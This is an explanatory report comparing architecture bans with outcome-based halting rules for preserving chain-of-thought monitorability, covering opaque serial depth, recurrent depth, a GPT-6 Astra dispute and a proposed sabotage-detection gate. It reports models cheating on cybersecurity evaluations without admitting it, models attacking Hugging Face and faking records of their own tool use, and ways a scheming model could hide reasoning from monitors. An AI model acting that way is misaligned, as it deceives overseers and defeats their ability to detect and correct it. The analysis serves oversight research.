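# Halting AI development on measured loss of chain-of-thought monitorability, compared with banning architectures

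## Readable reasoning and the two kinds of stopping rule

Reasoning models are AI language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Writing it makes the models much more capable, and it lets people or other AI models look for signs of cheating, sabotage or concealment in the text. Some researchers argue that developers should halt work on more capable models if the text stops revealing what a model is doing. They disagree about what should trigger the halt. Some would forbid designs that let a model reason without text, while others would test each model and stop when the tests show that its text is no longer informative.

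The disagreement became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days before the release, The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. According to Fortune (2026), he also expected such monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

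### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says current frontier models have around 100 layers. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text, and starts again from the first layer.

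Information can move up the stack from one layer to the next. It can also move forward along the text, because the computation for each token can use numbers already computed for earlier tokens. It cannot move back down the stack, so if the model reaches a useful intermediate result at layer 90, it can return that result to layer 10 for more work only by writing a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass.

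In serial reasoning, each step needs the result of the step before. A transformer does a lot of computation in parallel, and a longer prompt gives it more to process that way, but the number of serial steps it can take before writing a token depends mainly on its number of layers. A model with 100 layers that writes nothing before its answer has a chain of about 100 layers. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can stretch to about 100,000 layers, but it must pass through a token that an observer can read at least once every 100 layers.

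Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, connect this limit with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Their term "opaque serial depth" means the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. They note that, under widely believed conjectures, a computer can efficiently solve some problems step by step that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. Theoretical results like these show that a limit exists for large enough problems, but not where it falls for any particular task, so they leave open how much harm a 100-layer model could plan without writing anything down.

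### Chains of thought and the monitors that read them

People first obtained chains of thought by asking ordinary language models to think step by step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, put limited trust in that text because training pushes it, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. Developers train reasoning models differently, giving them tasks and using reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to a rewarded result. In the pure form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

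A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both to detect misbehaviour. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a human reviewer. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, during testing and after release.

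How well monitoring works depends on the model as well as the monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. CoT monitorability is the part that comes from the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. It rated frontier models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

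### Why the text might be informative, and how that could end

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers that included Pachocki, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI, and several universities and nonprofits. They gave two reasons for expecting a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour.

One reason models reason in text is necessity. If a task needs more serial reasoning than the layers can supply, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and whatever it stores there appears in the text. This helps a monitor only if the text is legible. Korbak and colleagues expect that it will be by default, because models first learn language by predicting human writing and go on using words much as people do. The architecture doesn't enforce this, and a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Necessity also doesn't guarantee that the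 incriminating part of the reasoning will appear in the text. A model might write out the innocent part of a hard problem and work through the rest internally.

The argument from necessity also covers only harms that are hard to cause. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms are probably hard to cause, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But they leave the question open, and expect a larger number of dangerous actions to become easy as people give AI systems more high-stakes work.

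The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their thinking down even when they don't need to. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak added that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning even when told to. But monitoring that relies on this tendency is not generally robust, according to the 2025 paper, and UK AISI has since seen it fail in practice. The institute gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and some wrote almost nothing at the step that the institute flagged.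 Looking up an answer online takes little planning, so these cases weaken the argument from propensity but barely affect the argument from necessity.

Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far came from necessity and how much from propensity. They did list four ways in which monitorability could degrade:

- Much heavier reinforcement learning on results alone could let the reasoning drift away from legible English, since nothing in that training rewards legibility.
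- Developers could train the reasoning directly, for instance to be shorter or free of offensive content, and so make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training that rewards only good-looking answers could spill over and tidy up the reasoning too, because the same network produces both.
- New architectures could let models do long reasoning in their internal numbers, which is latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese", and then they might not need to write any of it down.

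Only the last of these is a change of architecture. Korbak and colleagues also worry that monitorability could decline without a new design or a training mistake, because as models become capable of more complex reasoning within their existing layers, fewer tasks will force them to write out their reasoning. There are signs that this decline has begun. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in UK AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models and found many of these properties weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

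### Why the loss bears on halting

Developers sometimes lose safeguards without anyone proposing that they stop work. The case for treating the loss of chain-of-thought monitorability differently rests on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims but behaves as its developers want while it expects them to be watching. A scheming model that is waiting for an opportunity may act identically to a model with no hidden aims, but its reasoning may differ. In experiments where models pretended to share their developers' goals, the chain of thought often revealed the pretence. A developer who can no longer rely on the chain of thought has lost a means of stopping a scheming model and one of the few ways of finding out whether the model is scheming, so a long run without alarms would be weak evidence of safety.

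Monitors can also use evidence other than the chain of thought. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring actions alone as a floor, useful where a harmful act is obviously incriminating. They find methods that examine a model's internal numbers promising but immature. Developers have begun to use simple ones in some products, while the more advanced ones remain experimental. They rate the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have, and among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. This is important for a halt because it is expensive and someone must be persuaded to order it.

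Developers' own safety cases also rely on chains of thought. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a proposal posted online in 2026, says the main argument in developers' current risk reports is that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. This argument depends heavily on the models' need to discuss the details in their chains of thought. One reply to the proposal questioned whether the argument still holds, given recent serious failures at Anthropic and OpenAI that auditing and monitoring had not caught.

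A halt is not necessarily the right response to a loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues recommended a milder one, in which developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them with other factors when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. It might also accept a small fall in exchange for a large improvement in alignment, meaning how closely the model's aims match what its developers intend.

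OpenAI's practice is close to this. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a training run. With Astra, OpenAI measured and disclosed a decline in monitorability. It also judged the model better aligned than its predecessor and extended its monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. The model was already finished when OpenAI decided to release it.

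### The parts of a halting trigger

A halting trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a developer to stop training, scaling or deploying once it is met. A workable trigger specifies a measurement, a level, a scope, a decision-maker and a condition for resuming.

The measurement can be a fact about how the developer built the model, or a score from a test, such as how often a monitor catches the model when testers tell it to commit sabotage. The level is the measured value at which the trigger fires. For a test, the level means little unless the rule also states how hard testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt can make a capable model look harmless.

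*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would restrict internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of the model inside the company, which begins before any public release. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, considers a much broader restriction, in which governments coordinate a halt on both the development and the deployment of dangerous AI.

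Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met, whether that is the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. This is harder for anyone outside the company because designs and unreleased models are trade secrets. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It proposes transparency rather than a halt, but it describes how third parties could verify a company's statements about its designs without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a whistleblowing channel.

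The last part, the condition for resuming, determines whether a halt is a pause or a ban. A developer might have to undo the change that made the reasoning unreadable, or might only have to improve the monitor until it can again catch what the model does. If the rule doesn't specify which, the developer and whoever enforces the halt will have to negotiate the terms while an expensive model sits idle.

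An architecture-based rule requires a developer to stop if a model's design would let it reason at length without writing text. An outcome-based rule applies to any design and requires the developer to stop if tests show that monitors can no longer tell well enough what the model is doing.

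## Banning designs that reason without text

Every transformer does some reasoning without text between one token and the next. A rule against all such reasoning would ban every language model, so supporters of an architecture-based rule need a way to measure how much of it a design allows and a limit on that amount.

### Counting the longest silent computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps in a circuit rather than layers. Engineers don't agree on what a layer is, and some layers involve more serial work than others. A circuit here is a network of simple operations called gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

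Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a neural network *f* is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does what the network does:

Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

"Reasonable size" means the number of gates is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without that limit, a giant lookup table with an entry for every possible input could replace a network that reasons in many steps.

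An analyst then marks some points in the computation as interpretable: the prompt, the output and normally each token of the chain of thought. Each interpretable point *u* is the result of some function *f*ᵤ of the interpretable points before it, and opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions:

Opaque serial depth = the maximum, over interpretable points *u*, of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

Writing out more reasoning therefore adds almost nothing to a transformer's opaque serial depth.

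Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding *n* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *n* rounds, and most of a transformer's depth comes from such sums. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, at the longest text each model accepts. The bounds were 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Doubling the text length adds only eight steps to the smallest model's bound.

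They also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, without needing a trained model. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

Changing a model's design matters much more than changing its size. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens and *D* is the length of the list of numbers for each token.

| Design | What can bypass the text | How opaque serial depth grows |
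|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing beyond one pass up the layers | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that moves from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought with *N* steps | The last layer's numbers, which return as the next input | *N* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Lasting memory made of internal numbers | Anything the model stores and later reads | Without limit |
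| Text diffusion, which drafts a whole text and revises it in rounds | Nothing, if each draft counts as readable | As for one pass |

The best-known latent chain of thought is Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta. The model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If it does this 1,000 times before answering, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

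### What counts as a readable step

All these results depend on which points the analyst marks as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal test for that. They suggest either checking whether someone who sees only a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training optimised that point to do. Checking answers requires a finished model, so Redwood Research based its own version, published in September 2026, on how developers train the model.

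Redwood counts a step as readable under three main conditions. The model must first have learned to produce its outputs at that step by imitating material people understand, including prose, code and images. The developer must not have added outputs that had no meaning in that early training, such as invented tokens, blends of several tokens or raw internal numbers. The developer also must not have altered the model to use its tokens as a code for another kind of data. Redwood also excludes any step through which the developer trains by backpropagation, which adjusts a network by tracing errors backwards through it, because many small adjustments could fill the step with content that corresponds to nothing in human language.

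These conditions settle several cases that asking only whether a model writes text would leave open. A model can write ordinary English and still have a high depth if it also passes internal numbers from token to token. Text diffusion models have a low depth if only tokens pass between rounds, but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes internal numbers, so its depth is high. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, increases depth only moderately because a shallower calculation gives the same result.

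Redwood's most important choice is to count reasoning as readable text even if it becomes garbled during training, so the garbling doesn't change the model's depth. Redwood considered requiring legible text but decided against it, because developers would then have a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest. They also couldn't know a model's depth until they had trained it.

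Under these definitions, an exact version of the rule would forbid developers to train or deploy a general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth exceeds a fixed limit, measured at the longest text and the deepest setting at which the model works well. Redwood wants companies to report depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind offer it as a guide to choosing designs. Neither group proposes this rule, but anyone who wanted one could take the measurement from their work.

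### Banning recurrence or capping depth

A simpler rule would ban recurrence itself. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes the design this rule would target, which engineers call recurrent depth or a looped transformer. The model runs a block of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, and can run the block more times for a harder problem.

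In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a transformer with four layers runs its middle two layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, giving the model the same depth as a plain transformer with eight layers. A ban on recurrence forbids the looped model but permits the plain one. A cap on depth permits both models if it is set at eight layers or more, and otherwise forbids both.

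The cap better fits the rule's purpose, which is to stop a model from reasoning for long between readable steps. Both models do eight layers of work between tokens. If anything, the plain model probably does more in those layers, because it has learned parameters for all eight, while the looped model has them for only four.

But the ban has one advantage over a cap, because the number of loops is a setting that the developer can change. Running the small model's middle layers ten times instead of three raises its depth from eight to 22 without any new layers, whereas the plain model will always have eight. The model that Geiping and colleagues built averaged 32 loops in training and could make use of 64 afterwards, although some other looped models get worse when they run more loops than they trained with. A cap therefore has to apply to the largest number of loops that still improves the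 model's performance. If it applied only to the number in use during an inspection, a developer could raise the number afterwards.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The difference between these rules became important on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

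Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra's chain of thought would be much harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively and destroy monitorability altogether. Several other experts were also more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, and expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

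A few hours after the report, Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

Many people found this reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the following day, guessed that Astra used three or four loops. It argued that the situation was less gloomy than the first reactions suggested, because a model that shallow must still write out its reasoning on complex tasks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, compared Astra with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a 44-layer model.

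Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but did not think it was enough. He pointed out that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason silently had jumped above the earlier trend, and whether the new design made it natural to increase depth massively in a later training run. The published research is somewhat reassuring on that last point, because the largest published looped model uses only two loops, according to an AI-written literature summary in the same post. But that model has about 20 billion parameters, and there are no published results at the scale of a frontier model.

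After the release, people disagreed about why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's own tests. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, accepted that Astra used only a little recurrence but thought the fall was too large for improved capabilities alone to explain. Redwood called the cause unclear and said the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

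### What outsiders could learn from "a factor of two"

Pachocki's figure compares two undisclosed numbers, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. A ratio between two models is also meaningful only if the developer counts both the same way. Redwood allows more powerful gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, and its bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half their bound of 4,490.

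If OpenAI did, the figure is fairly reassuring about Astra's depth. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling would increase the depth of frontier transformers by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years. GPT-4 came out in 2023, about three and a half years before Astra, so a plain transformer that had followed this trend would also have reached about twice GPT-4's depth by September 2026.

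The figure's scope is less clear. Baert (2026) pointed out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that a limit on loops per token may not limit depth over a whole run. An ordinary transformer caches the numbers it computed for earlier tokens, and each layer reads only the entries from that same layer. But Geiping and colleagues describe a way of saving memory in which later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. If a model runs ten loops with room for five entries, the sixth loop replaces the entry from the first. The first loop of the next token can then read the result of the previous token's sixth loop. Reasoning could continue this way from token to token while the visible text was filler.

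There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache like this, and a reader of the post replied that doing so would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. But Pachocki didn't say whether he was measuring one token or a whole run. Baert also had several models do long sums without writing, and Astra managed chains about three times as long as any other model he tested. This may suggest greater depth, but a more capable model might also get further with the same depth.

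Outsiders couldn't have applied either a ban on recurrence or a cap at twice GPT-4's depth to Astra with confidence. The ban would probably have stopped it, judging by a leak that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied. The cap would have allowed it, but only OpenAI could check the number behind that conclusion.

### The case for a line based on design

Even so, a rule about design has advantages. A developer can calculate a planned model's depth from its architecture, its training recipe and the way it will run, before spending anything on training. Dropping an unsuitable design is also cheapest early in research.

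The definition is also more precise than the alternatives. Evaluators who measure monitorability have to choose tasks, monitors and prompts, and there is no agreed way to do so. Measuring depth requires judgment mainly in deciding what counts as readable, and the rest is arithmetic. Heavy latent reasoning is also easy to distinguish from current practice. Redwood found no open-weight model with a natural-language chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. A model with a depth of 10,000 per pass that took 1,000 latent steps would have a total depth of 10 million. A limit set almost anywhere between these figures would still catch designs like Coconut at full scale.

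A fixed limit also helps prevent a gradual loss of readability. A developer who weighs each change separately may accept a small loss for a useful gain in performance, then accept another, and end up with a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Hashim reports that some people saw any step that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they wanted a norm that no company trades monitorability for performance. A ban on recurrence is the simplest form of that norm. A cap on depth can serve the same purpose only if it is an absolute number, because if each model could have twice the depth of its predecessor, depth would increase 32-fold in five generations.

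### Where the limit should be

The wide gap helps a regulator identify extreme designs, but it doesn't show that models below it are safe. The safety researcher Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. He counts about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth could run 250 loops and still meet his criterion. Redwood's approximate formula gives the same pass a depth of about 8,000, so a limit is also of little use unless it specifies how to count operations.

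Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. So far, they agreed that a limit on depth has to be very low to guarantee much. He called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* found this plausible, partly because of rough evidence that a modest increase in layers makes a model much better at tasks it does without writing out its reasoning.

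The post's author had also lowered his estimate of how much silent reasoning a model needs to escape oversight. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and faked some records of their own tool use during the incident. A model that could silently work out how to fake those records might then hide the rest of its planning in them. The author doubted that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough to devise a robust way to do this, but thought ten or twenty times might be. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a limit in the middle of the gap would be much too high.

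A lower limit would catch more harmless designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps. These procedures account for most of the model's measured depth, but each one handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could not carry out dangerous reasoning. Redwood regards this as a flaw in its own definition and would make an exception. That is reasonable for a reporting scheme, but under a rule that halts development, every such exception would become a dispute in which the developer had a great deal of money at stake.

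### Checking depth without publishing the design

A regulator would also need facts that companies guard closely. Redwood Research's separate proposal for outside verification would have companies work with third parties to report regularly, perhaps every six months, on how opaque serial depth varies across all their general-purpose models near the frontier. The reports would cover any model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes the company never intends to release. Companies would state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, using the same published method for both. Reporting depth this way would have removed much of the ambiguity in Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4.

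Companies would also publish a policy on the designs they consider risky. The policy would explain which test results would persuade them that such a design does not reduce monitorability, and how they weigh monitorability against performance. A jump in depth would lead to closer testing and public argument, but the company could still continue.

The verifiers would depend on interviews and whistleblowers, so they could catch a false statement only if someone who knew the truth was willing to contradict it. That may be good enough for public reporting, but it is weaker support for a halt, because a halt would give the company a much stronger reason to interpret the definitions in its own favour.

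### Softer norms and the cost of keeping text

The industry's own norm is much weaker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published an *Issue Brief* in January 2026 that recommends: "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". The preference lasts until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal numbers, give similar insight. The Forum wants developers to treat harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, for example by rejecting a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible. It adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

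All else is seldom equal when a company chooses an architecture. A company could adopt recurrent depth because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model, and still say that it had followed the norm. Eight months after the brief appeared, nobody could use the brief to show that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). All developers might be better off if everyone kept readable designs, but each fears that a competitor will switch to something cheaper. The remedy depends on what they call the monitorability tax, the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements,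 and sketch ways to verify compliance with each.

If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement might hold. The tax may be modest at present for models that loop only a few times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a commentator who cites a paper in which running the same block twice was about as good as having 1.38 times as many parameters. A company might forgo that gain if its rivals did too. If designs like Coconut began to work well at the frontier, the tax could be far larger, and a company that kept to the agreement might fall behind one that never joined. Delaney and colleagues want governments to build the means of verification now, however large the tax turns out to be. They also want outside researchers to develop ways of monitoring the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve the current ones fails.

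### Models that keep the standard design

A model can also become harder to monitor without any change that these rules would detect. For example, a developer can train an ordinary transformer to do in one pass what it used to do in several written steps. Its visible reasoning gets shorter, but its opaque serial depth stays the same because it has no additional layers. The depth also stays the same when a model gets better at solving problems within its existing layers, or when monitorability declines for the training-related reasons that Korbak and colleagues listed.

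Redwood accepts this limitation. It describes depth as a complement to measures of monitorability and of what models can do without writing, and it also asks companies to share evidence from tests of finished models.

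## Stopping on measured evidence: the proposal and the arguments

An outcome-based rule would also cover a standard model that had become hard to monitor. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed such a rule online in 2026. It would restrict how companies use new models internally.

### Hubinger's gate

The rule applies after a company trains a model and before it uses the model internally. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a secret sabotage task hard enough to require careful planning. A monitor about as capable as the model watches for anything suspicious. If the model can complete the sabotage without the monitor catching it, the company may not use the model internally.

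The testers instruct the model to commit sabotage, so the result shows whether it could, regardless of whether it would choose to unprompted. The gate could therefore block a model with no bad intentions. Hubinger intends this, because a scheming model might pass a test of its intentions by behaving well, whereas a test of ability is accurate for any model that tries its best.

Elicitation is meant to ensure that the model performs as well as it can, and Hubinger thinks this is probably the trickiest part of his proposal. He would start by training the model on the sabotage tasks themselves, rewarding it for finishing them without alerting the monitor. He expects current models would still fail. In the long run, he thinks training directly against the monitor would be too severe a test, so he would instead match the pressure applied in the model's real training. For example, if the developer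 had put some pressure on the chain of thought, the testers would apply a similar amount.

The monitor may use any technique that the company uses in practice, including techniques that examine a model's internal numbers. One candidate is a method that turns those numbers into plain-language explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Hubinger, describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A company could count such a method towards passing the gate only if it also ran the method on the models its staff were using.

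A blocked company can improve its monitor until it catches the sabotage again. If a change in design or training caused the problem, the company can undo that change instead. Hubinger says that, in theory, a company should always have these options. But if the monitor fails because the model has become more capable overall, there is no particular change to undo. The company then has to build a better monitor, and if nobody knows how to build one, it has to wait.

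For this reason, one commenter described the proposal as a kind of cap on capabilities. As developers scale models up and train them to use fewer tokens, the models write out less of their reasoning, and the gate would eventually halt this development unless monitoring kept pace. People who want a halt whenever oversight fails will see this as a merit. But a company that thought it was only promising to avoid an exotic architecture would find that it had also promised to halt ordinary development if monitoring fell behind.

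The gate doesn't cover training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research inside sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems), then internal deployment, then external deployment. A model that escaped its sandbox during research could do harm before it reached Hubinger's gate. Hubinger doesn't expect a full ban at first. The companies might begin with a joint statement that nobody should deploy a model that fails the gate, or with a call for legislation.

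### The case for judging results

Hubinger presented the gate as acceptable to both sides of the dispute over latent reasoning. People who fear latent reasoning predict that models will use it to hide sabotage. Some who don't fear it expect interpretability methods to reveal what the models are thinking. Others defend training the chain of thought directly, because supervision might encourage models to write out more of their reasoning. These are all predictions about what auditors and monitors will catch, so Hubinger thinks the people who make them should be willing to let tests decide.

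The argument needs four premises:

1. A design or training method matters only through its effect on how easily people can detect harmful behaviour.
2. Tests can measure that effect.
3. The results can arrive while the developer is still able to change course.
4. Developers will act on results they don't like.

If all four are true, there is no need to ban a design in advance. Hubinger comes close to stating the first, since he thinks latent reasoning causes harm "pretty much entirely" by hiding sabotage.

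In the main reply in the same discussion, a critic thought the proposal reasonable and tentatively preferred it to no commitment at all. The critic had doubted that companies could ever agree on a limit tied to capability, and liked that Hubinger's limit moves as monitoring improves. But the critic thought that, while companies are racing each other, there were stronger arguments for a commitment not to train models that reason in latent space.

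### Whether only detection matters

Some researchers argue that latent reasoning would make the worst kinds of misalignment, such as scheming, more likely to arise. The critic pointed out that Hubinger's proposal doesn't address this. Testers tell every model to commit sabotage, so the test can't show whether a design makes models more inclined to attempt it unprompted. That would hardly matter with a perfect monitor. But if the monitor misses 2% of attempts, a design that raised the number of attempts from 100 to 200 would raise the number of successes from two to four without changing the test score.

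People also read chains of thought for purposes other than raising an alarm. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Hubinger also cares about auditing, but his sabotage test mainly measures monitoring.

A monitor only has to flag that something is wrong, but the people investigating the attack on Hugging Face had to reconstruct what many agents had done and why. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, doubted that they could have uncovered half of what they did without that text. A detector that gave accurate warnings without explanations might satisfy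 the gate and still leave investigators with very little to work from.

So the first premise is roughly right about sabotage that a monitor has to stop as it happens, but it leaves out other reasons readable reasoning is valuable. Hubinger could fix part of this by adding tests of auditing and investigation. A test of whether a design makes scheming more likely would be harder to add, because a scheming model would behave well in that test too.

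### What a sabotage test can measure

The critic's other main objection was that monitorability tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for, while a chain of thought can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. For example, a set of sabotage tests written before the Hugging Face attack might well have left out models faking records of their own tool use, but a person reading the reasoning could notice such a plan.

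If a new design removed this kind of accidental discovery, the company would lose a good deal of information, but scores on the existing tests might not change. The critic concluded that relying on scores and ignoring other information, such as a model's architecture, would make models look safer than they are. I think this is the hardest objection for Hubinger to answer, because testers can only add behaviours to the list if they know about them.

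Hubinger's preferred way of eliciting sabotage also requires an accurate record of the pressure that training put on a model's reasoning, because the test has to match that pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* shows that a developer may not have such a record. A company that didn't know it had trained on the reasoning would apply too little pressure in the test, and might pass a model that the gate should have stopped.

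### Arguing over a finished model

The gate can be applied only once there is a model to test, and by then the company has already paid for it. The critic expected this to distort every later decision. Staff who had worked hard on the model would have strong reasons to ship it, and they could dispute whether the elicitation had been fair or whether the test resembled how the company would really use the model. The same dispute would recur with each new model. The critic thought a rule that is tricky to judge and that people have strong incentives to subvert is a bad way to govern a high-stakes technology.

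If a company blocked by the gate claimed to have improved its monitor, someone would have to decide whether the improvement was enough, and the critic expected that decision always to lean towards deployment. Undoing a change of architecture means retraining the model, which is extremely expensive, so the critic expected companies to try something cheaper, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and then to argue about whether it had worked.

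Hubinger replied that evidence makes it easier to persuade a company. Once the company has clear results showing that a new kind of latent reasoning harms monitorability, its safety staff can push to remove that reasoning from the next training run. Without such results, they would be asking colleagues to give up a useful technique over a harm nobody had observed yet. His answer applies to the next model, on which the company has spent less, but it doesn't help much with the finished one, which the company will still want to use.

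The critic agreed that some evidence was better than none, but doubted that anyone could always produce it before the model existed. Developers can study the question in advance. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. The study appeared about two months after OpenAI released Astra, and it used indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect. It supports Hubinger's belief that researchers can study a design's effects, but doesn't show that they can do so in time.

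### A faster decline from the same starting point

The critic also raised a problem that would remain even if companies tested every model carefully. A new architecture might not make the first model that uses it harder to monitor, but might make each later generation lose monitorability faster than it otherwise would have.

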